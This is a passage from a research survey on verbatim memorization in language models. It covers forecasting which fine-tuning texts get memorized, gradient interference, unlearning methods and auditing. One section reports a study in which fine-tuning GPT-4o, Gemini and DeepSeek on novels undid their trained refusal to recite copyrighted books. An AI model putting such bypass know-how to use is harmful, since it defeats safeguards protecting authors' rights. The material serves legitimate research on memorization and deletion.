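A predictor with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms when memorization is rare. The AUC on FineWeb was 0.997, so on average about 0.3% of non-memorized sequences ranked above a memorized one. In a million sequences, that is about 3,000 false alarms, compared with only about 150 sequences that Pythia memorized.

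### Inspecting the top 1%

In a more practical test, Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a second million sequences from the same source, this time keeping the duplicates. They left out Enron because the first sample had used up the emails. They ranked the new sequences with the existing classifier and checked the top 1%, or 10,000 sequences. These are the results for Pythia 1.4B, with the memorization rate from the first sample:

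| Source | Memorized | Recall, perplexity alone | Recall, classifier | Precision, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 0.015% | 89.1% | 94.6% | 0.9% |
| PG-19 | 0.053% | 96.4% | 97.9% | 6.1% |
| OpenWebMath | 0.31% | 39.1% | 73.5% | 10.7% |
| The Stack | 2.56% | 27.5% | 32.8% | 46.0% |
| WildChat | 4.09% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 28.2% |

Recall on WildChat was low partly because a list of 10,000 sequences could contain at most a quarter of the roughly 40,000 that were memorized. But the classifier found only 7.2% of them, no more than a ranking by perplexity did, and inspecting ten times as many sequences raised recall only to 37.5%.

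Perplexity alone is competitive with the full classifier on web pages and books, and it requires no labels or gradients. The full classifier helps most on mathematical web pages, where it nearly doubles recall.

Repetition explains much of the difficulty with WildChat. When Borkar and colleagues kept the duplicates and added each sequence's copy count to the classifier's inputs, copy counts and compressibility alone gave an AUC of 0.960, compared with 0.791 for the loss features and 0.765 for the gradient features. A new theory's predictions would therefore have to outperform copy counts on some datasets and perplexity on others.

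The forecast can also take more compute than the training. Fine-tuning all the models and testing them for memorization took about 370 GPU-hours, while computing the features took about 1,100, mostly for the largest models. A company with a small dataset might do better to fine-tune a trial model and see what it memorizes. Ranking texts by perplexity takes much less compute, because it needs only one forward pass per text.

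### Removing the flagged texts

Borkar and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked 10% of sequences and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B again on the rest. As a control, they removed a random 10%.

| Source | Memorized, full data | Random 10% removed | Top 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% |
| PG-19 | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0% |
| OpenWebMath | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| The Stack | 3.72% | 3.65% | 1.87% |
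| WildChat | 4.87% | 4.54% | 2.90% |

Removing the flagged texts raised perplexity on unseen text from the same source by at most 1.6% and changed accuracy on five standard benchmarks by at most 1.7 percentage points.

On The Stack, removing the top 10% only halved the memorization rate, a smaller drop than the earlier test would suggest. In that test, the top 10% of the second sample contained 86% of the sequences that Qwen memorized. The two tests may have counted different kinds of sequences, since the precision and recall figures imply a memorization rate of only about 2% on the second sample. Or the model may have memorized other texts once the flagged ones were gone. Crosstalk theory allows for this, because removing strongly stored texts also removes the noise they add to the rest. Comparing the lists of memorized texts before and after removal would show whether this happened.

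### Other sources, models and sizes

The classifier also worked on datasets it wasn't trained on. When Borkar and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, the AUC for Pythia was between 0.907 and 0.998, except on WildChat, where it was between 0.765 and 0.849. When they trained it on one model family and tested it on another, the average AUC was 0.924, compared with 0.964 within a family. A company could therefore reuse an existing classifier instead of labeling a run of its own, with some loss of accuracy.

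They also fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on three of the sources. The share of memorized sequences grew as a power of model size:

| Source | Exponent | 95% confidence interval | Effect of a tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.72 | 2.7 times as many |
| WildChat | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 | 2.5 times as many |
| FineWeb | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.92 | 6.8 times as many |

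If each parameter held a fixed amount of memorized text, the exponent would be 1. The intervals are wide because there were only five model sizes, but all three exclude 1, so the capacity theorems do not predict these growth rates.

As in Pythia, the larger models memorized nearly all the texts that the smaller ones did. The 14-billion-parameter model memorized 93 to 95% of what the smallest one did. On The Stack, it also memorized roughly four times as many sequences, so a list of the smallest model's memorized texts would miss more than three quarters of them. Yet a classifier trained on that list predicted which texts the large model memorized with an AUC of 0.909. Biderman and colleagues had used a small model's memorized texts directly as the forecast, but such texts are more useful as examples for training a classifier.

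Forecasts get worse as models get larger. Even with a classifier trained for each model, the AUC fell from 0.969 for the smallest model to 0.909 for the largest on The Stack, and from 0.877 to 0.809 on WildChat.

### Similar text elsewhere in the dataset

To find out why some texts are easier to memorize, Borkar and colleagues divided the sequences into four groups. Sequences in the first have a very low loss under the starting model. The rest start with a higher loss and are grouped by whether one gradient step lowers it by more than, about, or less than the usual amount for sequences with a similar starting loss.

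Between 39% and 78% of the memorized sequences from web pages, books, mathematics and code were in the fast group, depending on the source and model. Only about a quarter of those from WildChat were in the fast group, and another 21 to 26% were in the slow group, which the features barely distinguish from non-memorized text.

They then matched memorized and non-memorized sequences with nearly the same starting loss and the same response to a gradient step. For each suffix, they counted how often its runs of eight tokens appeared elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. These are the median counts for Pythia:

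| Source | Fast group, memorized | Fast group, matched | Slow group, memorized | Slow group, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | 7,300 | 2,600 | 9,700 | 229 |
| OpenWebMath | 4,700 | 35 | 1,500 | 38 |
| WildChat | 4,500 | 106 | 5,600 | 84 |

The matched sequences are similar under the starting model, but the memorized ones share far more wording with the rest of the dataset. Pythia's results on Enron were an exception, as the memorized emails shared less wording than their matches, perhaps because so many emails contain the same headers and disclaimers. When overlap was measured with runs of 32 tokens, the memorized emails again had more.

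In tests by Huang and colleagues, Pythia 6.9B retained at most about 12 tokens from one exposure. Similar passages therefore probably helped these models memorize many of the 50-token suffixes they learned in one pass. None of the six features can detect this effect, because they all depend only on the starting model and a single text.

### Text that other training data overwrites

Whether training on one text helps or harms the memory of another is the subject of the September 2026 study by Eichin and colleagues. They examined Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters at checkpoints throughout pretraining. At each checkpoint, they simulated one training update and split the resulting change in a text's loss into parts caused by the text itself, by the other training data and by weight decay. Each part is

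$$\text{change in loss}=-\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi,u)$$

where *u* is that part of the weight update, and *Φ* is the gradient of the text's loss, averaged over the path from the old weights to the new ones. The length of *Φ* shows how sensitive the text is to changes in the weights, and the length of *u* shows how far the weights move. The cosine is their alignment. If it is positive, the update improves the model's prediction of the text. If it is negative, the update makes the prediction worse, and at zero the update leaves it unchanged.

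The sample contained 128 sequences, 32 in each of four groups. Two groups contained memorized sequences, split by whether a sequence had more than five copies in the training data, following Prashanth and colleagues' distinction between recitation and recollection. The other two groups contained sequences that were not memorized, split the same way.

In Pythia 1B, memorized texts were more closely aligned with their own updates than non-memorized texts were. The average cosine similarity was between 0.3 and 0.4 for the heavily repeated memorized texts and about 0.25 for the rare ones, compared with about 0.18 for both groups of non-memorized text. The alignment was strongest in the lower layers, and the MLP layers contributed more than attention did.

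Other training data affected the two memorized groups differently. For repeated texts, alignment with the rest of the data became negative after 256 steps and kept falling. Other data were constantly overwriting these texts, so the model needed more copies to restore them. The alignment of rare memorized texts stayed close to zero, meaning they lay in directions that other updates mostly did not change. Eichin and colleagues conclude that this is why the model could keep them after only a few exposures.

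That explains how a rare text survives, but not why the model memorized it. Rare texts that the model did not memorize also had an alignment near zero. The two groups differ only in their alignment with a text's own update, and that difference is modest.

The negative alignment of repeated texts may also result from memorization rather than being an independent property. If copies of a text keep appearing but its loss has stopped falling, training on other texts must be undoing the improvement from each copy.

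### How much the new features add

Eichin and colleagues tested whether their measurements could predict which sequences the finished model would memorize. They fitted a simple linear classifier and compared it with one that used only the cross-entropy loss on each sequence at the same checkpoint. Half of the 128 sequences were memorized, so guessing would give 50%. These are the accuracies at step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training:

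| Model | Loss alone | Loss and alignment features |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 77.3% | 88.3% |

The improvement is 8 more correct predictions out of 128 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. In Pythia 1B, the alignment features without the loss reached only 75.0%. Once the classifier had the loss, a text's alignment with its own update added little. The useful additions were the text's sensitivity to weight changes and its alignment with other data and with weight decay, which all concern how easily the model might forget the text.

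The sample has weaknesses besides its size. Eichin and colleagues took the non-memorized sequences from the end of the training data, so the checkpoints had not yet trained on them, but they had already trained on some of the memorized ones. This difference matters less at step 10,000 than later, when accuracy was higher. Eichin and colleagues also could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the sequences listed as memorized, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

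The updates were also simulated. Pythia's developers did not publish the optimizer's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues estimated part of it and left out the momentum. They present the classifier as a check on their explanation and think it needs too much computation to run on a whole training set.

### Signal and crosstalk as gradients

These findings can be restated in the terms of associative memory. Suppose that a model takes one small step of plain gradient descent on text *z* with learning rate *η*. The loss *ℓ* on another text *x* then changes by about

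$$\Delta\ell(x)\approx-\eta\,\nabla\ell(x)\cdot\nabla\ell(z)$$

If *z* is *x* itself, the right side is −*η*‖∇*ℓ*(*x*)‖². This change is the signal, and it always lowers the loss. If *z* is a different text, the change can raise or lower it, and the sum of these changes over the dataset is the crosstalk.

The link to stored pairs is exact for a linear layer. At one token position, the gradient is an outer product of the layer's input *k* and its error signal *e*, as in the dual form described earlier. The dot product of two such gradients is

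$$\nabla\ell(x)\cdot\nabla\ell(z)=(k_x\cdot k_z)(e_x\cdot e_z)$$

For longer texts, one adds this up over all pairs of positions.

Suppose the inputs for texts *x* and *z* have a dot product of 0.6. The correct next token is A for *x* and B for *z*, so their error signals are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which have a dot product of −2. Multiplying the two dot products gives 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, so a training step on *z* with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the loss on *x* by 0.12. The same step would lower that loss by 0.12 if A were correct for both texts, and would leave it unchanged if the inputs were perpendicular.

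The three cases correspond to near-copies that reinforce each other, similar openings whose endings conflict, and distinctive texts that other data do not affect. The formula therefore accounts for the effect of shared wording that Borkar and colleagues found and for both patterns that Eichin and colleagues found in memorized text. It also shows that two of the six features in the fine-tuning classifier, the absolute fall in loss and the gradient's length, both measure signal and are almost the same measure. For a small step, the fall in loss is the learning rate times the square of the gradient's length.

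The match is weaker for self-alignment. Under plain gradient descent, a text's gradient and the update from training on it point in the same direction, so a small step would give a cosine close to 1 for every text. The measured values of 0.18 to 0.4 must come mostly from Adam's rescaling of the updates. The dual form leaves out this rescaling, so it does not predict that memorized texts have higher self-alignment.

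Neither forecasting method draws much on retrieval theory. Borkar and colleagues took their features from earlier work on compressibility, perplexity and how quickly models learn individual examples. Eichin and colleagues used an exact accounting of gradient descent that would apply equally to a network without attention. Both methods need attention to compute the loss, but neither measures which tokens the heads attend to. Their success therefore gives some support to theories that treat the weights as a store of key-value pairs, but it isn't evidence that attention patterns reveal which training texts a model will reproduce.

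### Forecasts of forgetting

Researchers have already tried to use gradient overlap to forecast forgetting, though not verbatim memorization. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) showed mathematically that how much a model forgets about an example depends on how many steps it takes on other examples and how similar those are to the first. They also trained a small language model that saw one story every 40 steps. Its loss on the story fell with each exposure and rose between exposures.

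Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, corrected single errors in language models and predicted which previously correct answers would become wrong. They derived a formula from gradient overlaps and compared it with a baseline that looked only at how often each answer had been lost in earlier corrections. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

| Model | Weights updated | Past frequency | Gradient formula |
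|---|---|---|---|
| BART0 Large | Output layer | 63.0 | 69.6 |
| FLAN-T5 Large | Output layer | 60.0 | 68.4 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | Output layer | 63.6 | 59.0 |
| BART0 Large | All | 55.8 | 43.3 |
| FLAN-T5 Large | All | 48.4 | 12.7 |

The output layer is a linear memory with fixed keys, as the theory assumes, and the formula did better there in two of three cases. It failed when all the weights could change. Calculating every gradient would have taken too much computation, so Jin and Ren still used only the output layer's overlaps. The failure therefore shows that this shortcut doesn't work for a whole network, but the full formula might.

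Jin and Ren (2024) report a more discouraging result in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*. They fine-tuned OLMo models on 85 tasks and measured how much worse the models became at predicting about 140,000 documents from their original training data. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation between forgetting and the dot product of gradients was only 0.06. Past forgetting was a much better predictor. A simple formula that gave each document a fixed susceptibility and each task a fixed strength explained more than half of the variation in forgetting.

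The low correlation may partly reflect the formula for the change in loss, which holds for one small update, while the gradients change over a whole fine-tuning run. Average loss on a document is also a much less specific measure than exact recall of a passage. Still, a low correlation in such a large sample makes it doubtful that a gradient-based interference score would work well without further refinement.

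### An experiment to settle the question

The direct test would be to add an interference score to the best existing forecast and see whether it improves. For a text *x* in a fine-tuning dataset, the score could be

$$C(x)=\sum_{z\neq x}\nabla\ell(x)\cdot\nabla\ell(z)=\nabla\ell(x)\cdot\big(G-\nabla\ell(x)\big)$$

where *G* is the sum of the gradients of all texts. A positive score means that the rest of the dataset helps the model learn *x*, on balance, and a negative score means that it interferes. With a million texts, the first form would require nearly a trillion dot products. The second needs only one per text once *G* is known. A version for Adam would rescale the gradients of the other texts as the optimizer does.

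Almost any text in a dataset helps the model adapt to the style of the others, and in a single total this general benefit could hide a few damaging conflicts. A second score should therefore add up only the negative terms from the texts whose openings the starting model represents most similarly to the opening of *x*.

Researchers could compute both scores for the datasets that Borkar and colleagues used and compare four forecasts on a separate fine-tuning run:

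1. perplexity alone
2. all six existing features
3. the six features plus the number of copies and the amount of shared wording
4. everything in the third forecast plus the interference scores

The comparison between the last two matters most, because shared wording takes little compute and can substitute for part of what the interference scores measure. Recall in the top 1% would be a better metric than AUC. FineWeb and PG-19 leave almost no room for improvement, so the main tests should be OpenWebMath, The Stack and WildChat.

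The scores could also improve the forecast simply by capturing some property of the text itself. As a control, researchers could calculate *C*(*x*) with the value of *G* from an unrelated dataset. If this improved the forecast just as much, crosstalk would not explain the improvement.

Training order offers another check. If later updates overwrite earlier ones, the score should count only the texts that come after *x*. Fine-tuning the same model several times on the same texts in different orders would show whether a text is less likely to stay memorized when conflicting texts follow it. Its wording, perplexity and number of copies would be the same in every run.

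Researchers could run an even more decisive test by inserting ten copies of a new text into a dataset, then adding either unrelated passages or passages that begin much like the text but end differently. The openings should not be identical, because then no model could tell which ending to produce. The planted text's six features would be the same in both cases, so the current classifier would give the same forecast. But crosstalk theory predicts that the model is less likely to memorize the text when the added passages conflict with it.

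All these tests concern memory in the weights. Researchers could test whether attention has predictive value of its own by adding the starting model's attention entropy on each prefix to the fourth forecast. They could also compute the interference scores from the query and key matrices alone, to see whether the texts the model fails to memorize are those that share an address with other texts.

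## Deleting a memory from a trained model

Data-protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR and California's CCPA let people ask a company to erase their personal data. If a language model has trained on the data, the surest response is to retrain it without them, which is usually too expensive. Unlearning methods instead change the finished model. Whether this can work depends on how the model stores a text, and retrieval theory predicts a different outcome for each possibility:

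- **Separate entries:** If a text has its own key and value, deleting the pair removes the text and leaves everything else intact.
- **Shared weights:** If many texts share the same weights, subtracting one of them damages others, especially those with similar keys.
- **Blocked cues:** If an edit only stops the prompt from reaching the stored value, the model no longer reproduces the text but still contains it. Another prompt or further training could bring it back.

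### Subtraction in a Hopfield network

Hopfield's original network stores a pattern by adding its outer product to the weights. Subtracting the same outer product deletes the pattern exactly, because it leaves the weights as they would be if the network had never stored it.

The word "unlearning" had a different meaning in early work on these networks. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *'Unlearning' has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, wanted to weaken spurious memories. In their example, a network that has stored "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey" may also recall "Walter, grey". They started the network in a random state, let it settle into a stable state *μ*, and then changed the weight between neurons *i* and *j* by

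$$\Delta T_{ij}=-\varepsilon\,\mu_i\mu_j$$

with *ε* = 0.01. Repeating this many times mostly weakens the states that the network reaches most often. In a network with 32 neurons and five stored patterns, some patterns initially attracted three times as many random starts as others. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4 and made spurious states less common. The aim was therefore to improve recall of the stored patterns, not to delete one. But too much unlearning eventually destroyed the stored patterns as well.

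### Models with removable entries

Deleting a memory is simple when a model stores each one separately. *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes MUNKEY, an image classifier with an entry for every training image. Each entry has a key, which a fixed encoder computes from the image, and a value, a vector that the classifier learns during training. To classify a new image, MUNKEY finds the entries with the most similar keys, makes one prediction with each of their values, and averages the predictions using softmax weights. Unlearning an image means deleting its key and value, which requires only the image's identifier and changes none of the classifier's weights.

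Those weights also learned from every image, so they could still retain something about a deleted one. To discourage this, Laguna and colleagues randomly hid either the image or its value during training, so the classifier could not rely on only one. They say the design encourages the resulting separation but does not formally guarantee it. They checked for remaining traces with membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether an image was in the training set. MUNKEY outperformed every method they tested that edits a model after training.

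Fountzoulas (2026), in *Kathleen Remembers*, demonstrated deletion from a memory without separate slots. A small language model without attention stores facts in a single vector of 2,048 numbers. For each fact, it combines fixed random keys with the values and adds the results to the vector. To erase a fact, a program recomputes what that fact added and subtracts it. These are the accuracies for passages that contained five facts:

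| Passage length | Before erasure | Erased fact | Other four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bytes | 82.5% | 4.3% | 84.1% |
| 2,048 bytes | 81.0% | 3.1% | 84.5% |

Guessing would give 3.8%. Accuracy on the erased fact was also close to chance when Fountzoulas read the answer from the memory alone, so the rest of the model was not just overriding a fact that was still there. The other facts became slightly easier to recall, as expected with less crosstalk. The same subtraction can also show which fact an answer came from. For every correct byte, erasing the true source fact lowered the byte's score more than erasing any other fact did.

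The facts came from the passage the model was reading, not from its training data, so the experiment is closer to deleting a line from a prompt than to unlearning a document.

### Why subtraction fails in ordinary weights

Subtraction can delete a fact from Fountzoulas's memory because what the model writes for that fact depends only on a few bytes of nearby text, not on what the memory already contains. Gradient descent lacks this property because each update depends on the error left after all earlier updates.

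Suppose a layer with one output trains on text A, whose key is (1, 0), and then on text B, whose key is (0.6, 0.8). The correct output for both is 1, the weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 1. Text A adds (1, 0) to the weights. The layer's output for text B is then already 0.6, so text B adds only 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32). Subtracting text A's update gives a different result from never training on it:

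| Weights | Output for text A | Output for text B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on both texts | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Text A's update subtracted | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Trained only on text B | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Subtraction weakens text B by more than half, because the layer had used text A's weights to store part of text B. It also removes too much of the output for text A. A layer that had never seen text A would still give an output of 0.60 for it, because text A is similar to text B. Subtraction would be exact if the two keys were perpendicular.

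Even this imperfect subtraction would require a record of what each text added. Pythia 6.9B's training took about 143,000 updates, each calculated from 1,024 sequences. Storing every update at 16 bits per weight would take about 2 petabytes, and each update would still combine the effects of all its sequences. Subtracting one copy of a passage might not help much either, since nearly all the passages this model memorized appeared many times in its training data.

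Laguna and colleagues call the general problem entanglement, meaning that training stores details of individual examples and broadly useful features in the same weights. A company can avoid this by building a model like MUNKEY, but only if it chooses that design before training.

### Blocking the cues to a book

Dinh and colleagues suggest that their work on attention could lead to a less invasive way to unlearn. They distinguish three outcomes of retrieval. If the query matches a key and the right value is present, the model remembers. If the match fails, the model forgets even though the content is still available, as when a person has a word on the tip of the tongue. If the query retrieves the wrong content, the model hallucinates.

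The key swaps described in the first section were meant to cause forgetting, and the value swaps were meant to cause hallucination. The swaps applied only while the model processed the prompt, and it returned to its own keys and values after the first generated token. The value swaps changed average perplexity very little.

They tested distinctive words as cues using public-domain classics such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. A model could recite between 31 and 811 passages per book. For each book, they made three lists of 20 keywords, one each with GPT-4o, the model's own attention keys, and LXT, a general method for finding which input words influence the output. They then set the attention keys of these words to zero, in most models in only one to four heads. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen words in each passage.

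In most models, recall fell more when Dinh and colleagues blocked keywords than when they blocked random words. The two Llama 2 models were exceptions, which they attribute to the models' smaller vocabularies. Blocking the words on the LXT list reduced recall the most, but the list included common words such as "be", "had" and "this", and blocking them also made the models' writing more repetitive and less natural. The difference between keywords and random words was clearest in OLMo 2 13B, but this was the only model in which they changed every head in every layer.

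Other words can still attend to a keyword whose key is zero, because a score of zero gives a positive weight after the softmax. Dinh and colleagues treat such a key as if it blocked attention completely. In the first section's example, setting Oslo's key to zero would reduce its attention weight from 0.867 to 0.107 and raise Rome's to 0.787. The head would then return mostly Rome, but Oslo's value would still be there, so restoring the key would make the head return mostly Oslo again.

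Copying from the prompt could also explain the results, without any memory of the training data. If a passage about Alice continues with her name, the model may copy the name from the prompt. Blocking "Alice" would prevent this and ruin an exact match, even if "Alice" did nothing to retrieve the stored passage. Blocking random words doesn't control for this, because they are less likely to reappear in the continuation. It would be better to block keywords that don't occur in the continuation, or to measure how much the same blocking reduces correct predictions on unseen stories.

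Dinh and colleagues call the intervention naive because their choices of neurons and of the number of keywords were largely arbitrary. Their method of finding keywords also handles only single words, so it can identify "rabbit" but not "White Rabbit". The intervention is also weak as a form of unlearning, because it leaves the weights holding the text unchanged. Like removing attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia, it only suppresses recall, so anyone who runs the original model can recover the passage.

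### Reactivating a forgotten task

In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) argue that people usually forget because retrieval fails, not because the memory is gone. They cite an experiment in which people learned to associate words with locations. Over time, the participants remembered fewer locations, but they recalled the remaining ones as precisely as before.

To illustrate the idea, they trained a small neural network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then trained it to tell T-shirts from trousers. Its accuracy fell from about 99% to about 9% on the digits and rose to about 95% on the clothes. They then used the dual form of the network's linear layers to identify the key-value pairs from the digit training, and multiplied them all by a number *β* greater than 1. The network could classify digits again without further training on them.

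For each layer, this is the same as changing the weights to

$$W(\beta)=W_0+\beta\,\Delta_{\text{digits}}+\Delta_{\text{clothes}}$$

where *W*₀ is the starting matrix and each *Δ* is the total change from one task. The digit updates were still part of the sum, and the later ones had not cancelled them out.

However, *Δ* for the digits can't be calculated from the final weights alone. Calculating it requires a record of the training, or copies of the network from before and after the digit task. The later copy could already classify digits, so anyone able to perform this recovery would not need it. A person who receives only a finished language model has neither the training record nor these copies.

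The network chose between four labels, so random guessing would have given 25% accuracy. Its 9% accuracy on the digits suggests that it mostly gave them the labels for clothes. If so, some of the apparent loss of knowledge was only a shift toward the clothing labels. Gershman and colleagues' graph shows accuracy only on the digits, so it is unclear whether amplifying the old task made the network worse at the new one.

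### Gradient ascent on memorized code

Engineers can't subtract a text's original updates from a language model, so many use gradient ascent, which reverses normal training by changing the weights to make the text less likely. Chu, Wan and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that write code in *Scrub It Out!*. They collected 50,000 memorized samples with sensitive content, such as email addresses, passwords and access keys. Their method, CodeEraser, uses gradient ascent only on the sensitive part of each sample and is meant to preserve the code around it.

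In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, CodeEraser reduced memorization of the targeted samples by 93.89%, and the model kept 99.00% of its original performance. Processing took about 47 seconds per sample.

One of their measures of memorization was the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. They consider a training sample safe if it scores below the average for unseen code, which was 41% for this model. This is a sensible way to account for predictable text, but the unseen code came from two collections of programming exercises, which differ from the repository files that contain passwords.

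The small loss of performance seems to contradict the prediction that deletion damages other memories. But an average score can't show whether the model lost a few texts with keys similar to those of the deleted ones. A more direct test would be to measure recall of memorized samples that resemble the deleted ones but weren't meant to be deleted.

Gradient ascent adds new key-value pairs that oppose the original ones instead of removing them, which may work for one prompt and not for another. Suppose a layer has stored the same value under two cues, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and responds to each with a strength of 1.6. Subtracting 1.6 × (1, 0) reduces the response to the first cue to zero. The response to the second falls by 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96, which leaves 0.64, or 40% of the original. An auditor who tested only the first cue would wrongly conclude that the value was gone.

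### Testing whether deleted text comes back

The figures for CodeEraser measure the model's behavior right after unlearning. Testing whether the content is still in the model requires trying to recover it, for example by changing the prompts, training the model a little more, or lowering its numerical precision.

Companies often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, and this can undo unlearning. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.47, rounding to the nearest 0.25 gives 0.50 in both cases. Small changes to the weights are less likely to harm the model's other abilities, but rounding is more likely to undo them. Recovering a memory this way would not be evidence about keys or cues, since it depends only on the size of the changes.

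Retraining is more informative. If the unlearned model trains on related material that doesn't include the deleted text and then reproduces the exact wording, the wording must still have been in its weights. If the new training data do include the deleted text, recovery alone proves little, because any model can learn a text it sees often enough. Evidence that the text was still stored would require the unlearned model to relearn it faster than a model that never saw it. Both models should have had the same amount of earlier training, since the experiments on random strings suggest that transformers memorize new material faster as training goes on.

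### Books that reappear after fine-tuning

The best-known study of recovery concerns text that developers had suppressed but not tried to delete. AI companies train chatbots not to recite copyrighted books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether further fine-tuning reverses this. They used novels by Haruki Murakami to fine-tune GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose, then tested the models on 51 books by 32 other authors.

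The main measure, coverage, is the share of a book's words that fall within a matching run of at least five words. It combines the matches from 100 attempts at every passage. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% coverage, and no matching run exceeded 26 words. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the three models averaged 48.5% on the other authors' books, and the longest run exceeded 460 words.

Llama 3.1 405B can be compared before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, because its developer released both versions. Coverage was 92.0% in the original model, fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% after instruction tuning, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami.

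The models hadn't seen the tested books during fine-tuning, so any long passages they reproduced must have come from earlier training. In tests on *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had a similar effect to fine-tuning on Murakami's, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had a much smaller one. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text from a model's original training data restores the model's access to what it has stored.

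In September 2026, Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argued that the coverage figures are invalid. Cooper, a co-author of several of the extraction studies described earlier, accepts that the longest passages are real extraction and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning can reveal a great deal of memorized text. The criticism concerns how much of it the study found:

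- Five words are too few to rule out coincidence. The usual minimum for extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words.
- The summaries contained names, events and phrases from each passage in their original order. A capable model could rebuild short runs of the original from these without having memorized the book.
- The study has no test on books published after the models' training, which would show how much coverage the method produces when there is nothing to remember.

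Cooper also points out that GPT-4o fine-tuned on machine-written stories still reached 19.4% coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale*, although its longest exact match was 18 words. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, but no run longer than 20 words came from the passage that the summary described.

Cooper's other complaint was that Liu and colleagues did not report how long the matches were. One version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* does include this breakdown:

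| Length of matching run | Share of covered words, other authors' books | Share of covered words, same author's books |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

The second column is for models fine-tuned on Murakami, and the third is for models fine-tuned and tested on the same author. Multiplying 5.6% by the average coverage of 48.5% suggests that runs of at least 50 words made up only about 3% of a typical book by another author. GPT-4o reproduced much more of a few popular books, including 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games* in runs of that length.

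In the same version, Liu and colleagues also scored books against text that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books, and average coverage was 11.1%. This gives an idea of how many matches are due to common phrases, but not of how many come from the summaries, since those summaries described other books. They also found almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with its passage and the longest exact match. That is some evidence that leakage from the summaries doesn't explain the long matches, but only a test on unseen books could settle the question for short ones.

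Cooper is right that a coverage of 85 or 90% doesn't mean a model can recite most of a book. But the long passages still show that text can remain in a model's weights after training has made the model stop producing it, which is what matters for deletion.

### Does recovery point to a retrieval mechanism?

These results fit the prediction for blocked cues better than the other two. Instruction tuning made the text hard to obtain, and later training on different books brought some of it back. But this evidence concerns suppression and doesn't show that gradient ascent or other unlearning methods leave the content in place, although the opposing pairs that gradient ascent adds are a good reason to suspect that it does.

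Liu and colleagues go further and argue that the models store books as an associative memory, with authors and plots as keys. Their evidence is that a model prompted with a summary of one part of a book often reproduced a different part. This was true of 39.9% of GPT-4o's matching runs longer than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's. The passages from other parts were 4.4 times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be among the 10% most similar to the prompt.

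A memory with overlapping keys would make this kind of error, but a model without such a memory might too. A summary of one scene could lead the model to write a few words that also occur in a similar scene, and those words could then prompt the memorized text as any ordinary prefix would. Some passages may also be easy to trigger with almost any prompt, as some patterns in the 1983 Hopfield network attracted three times as many random starts as others. In *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries triggered the same passage. Comparing each passage with others that appear equally often would show whether similarity still matters.

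Recovery in general has explanations that don't involve retrieval. Instruction tuning may teach a model to prefer paraphrase, and fine-tuning on novels may teach it to prefer literary prose, with no change in how it finds stored text. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so modest further training could undo its effects in almost any kind of neural network. Failed deletion is therefore evidence that content remains in the weights, but not that attention retrieves it by matching a query to a key.

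The key-value account makes a more specific prediction: if researchers unlearn a passage with one prompt and then test others that originally worked equally well, recall should survive best for the prompts whose internal vectors are least similar to the first prompt's. In the example with two cues, the overlap was 0.6, so the remaining response was 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Confirming this prediction would support a key-value memory in the weights, but it wouldn't show that attention supplies the address for retrieving the passage.

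Researchers could test that by taking a model that has stopped reciting a text and restoring its earlier attention weights while leaving its MLP layers unchanged. If recall returned, the change had mainly affected how the model finds the text. If recall returned only when they restored the MLP layers instead, the change had affected the stored content or the way those layers read their input. Researchers could already run this experiment on suppressed books, using the released versions of Llama 3.1 from before and after instruction tuning. For unlearning, they would only need to keep a copy of the model from before the deletion.

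## Auditing what Llama, OLMo and commercial models have stored

An auditor can find memorized text in a trained model without knowing how the model retrieves it. Auditors usually give the model the opening of a text, calculate the probability it assigns to the real continuation, and compare this with the result for text that wasn't in the training data. In 2026, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turned this comparison into a test with a known error rate.

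### Choosing the score and the controls

The score is the probability of the whole suffix *s*, which has *ℓ* tokens, after the prefix *p*:

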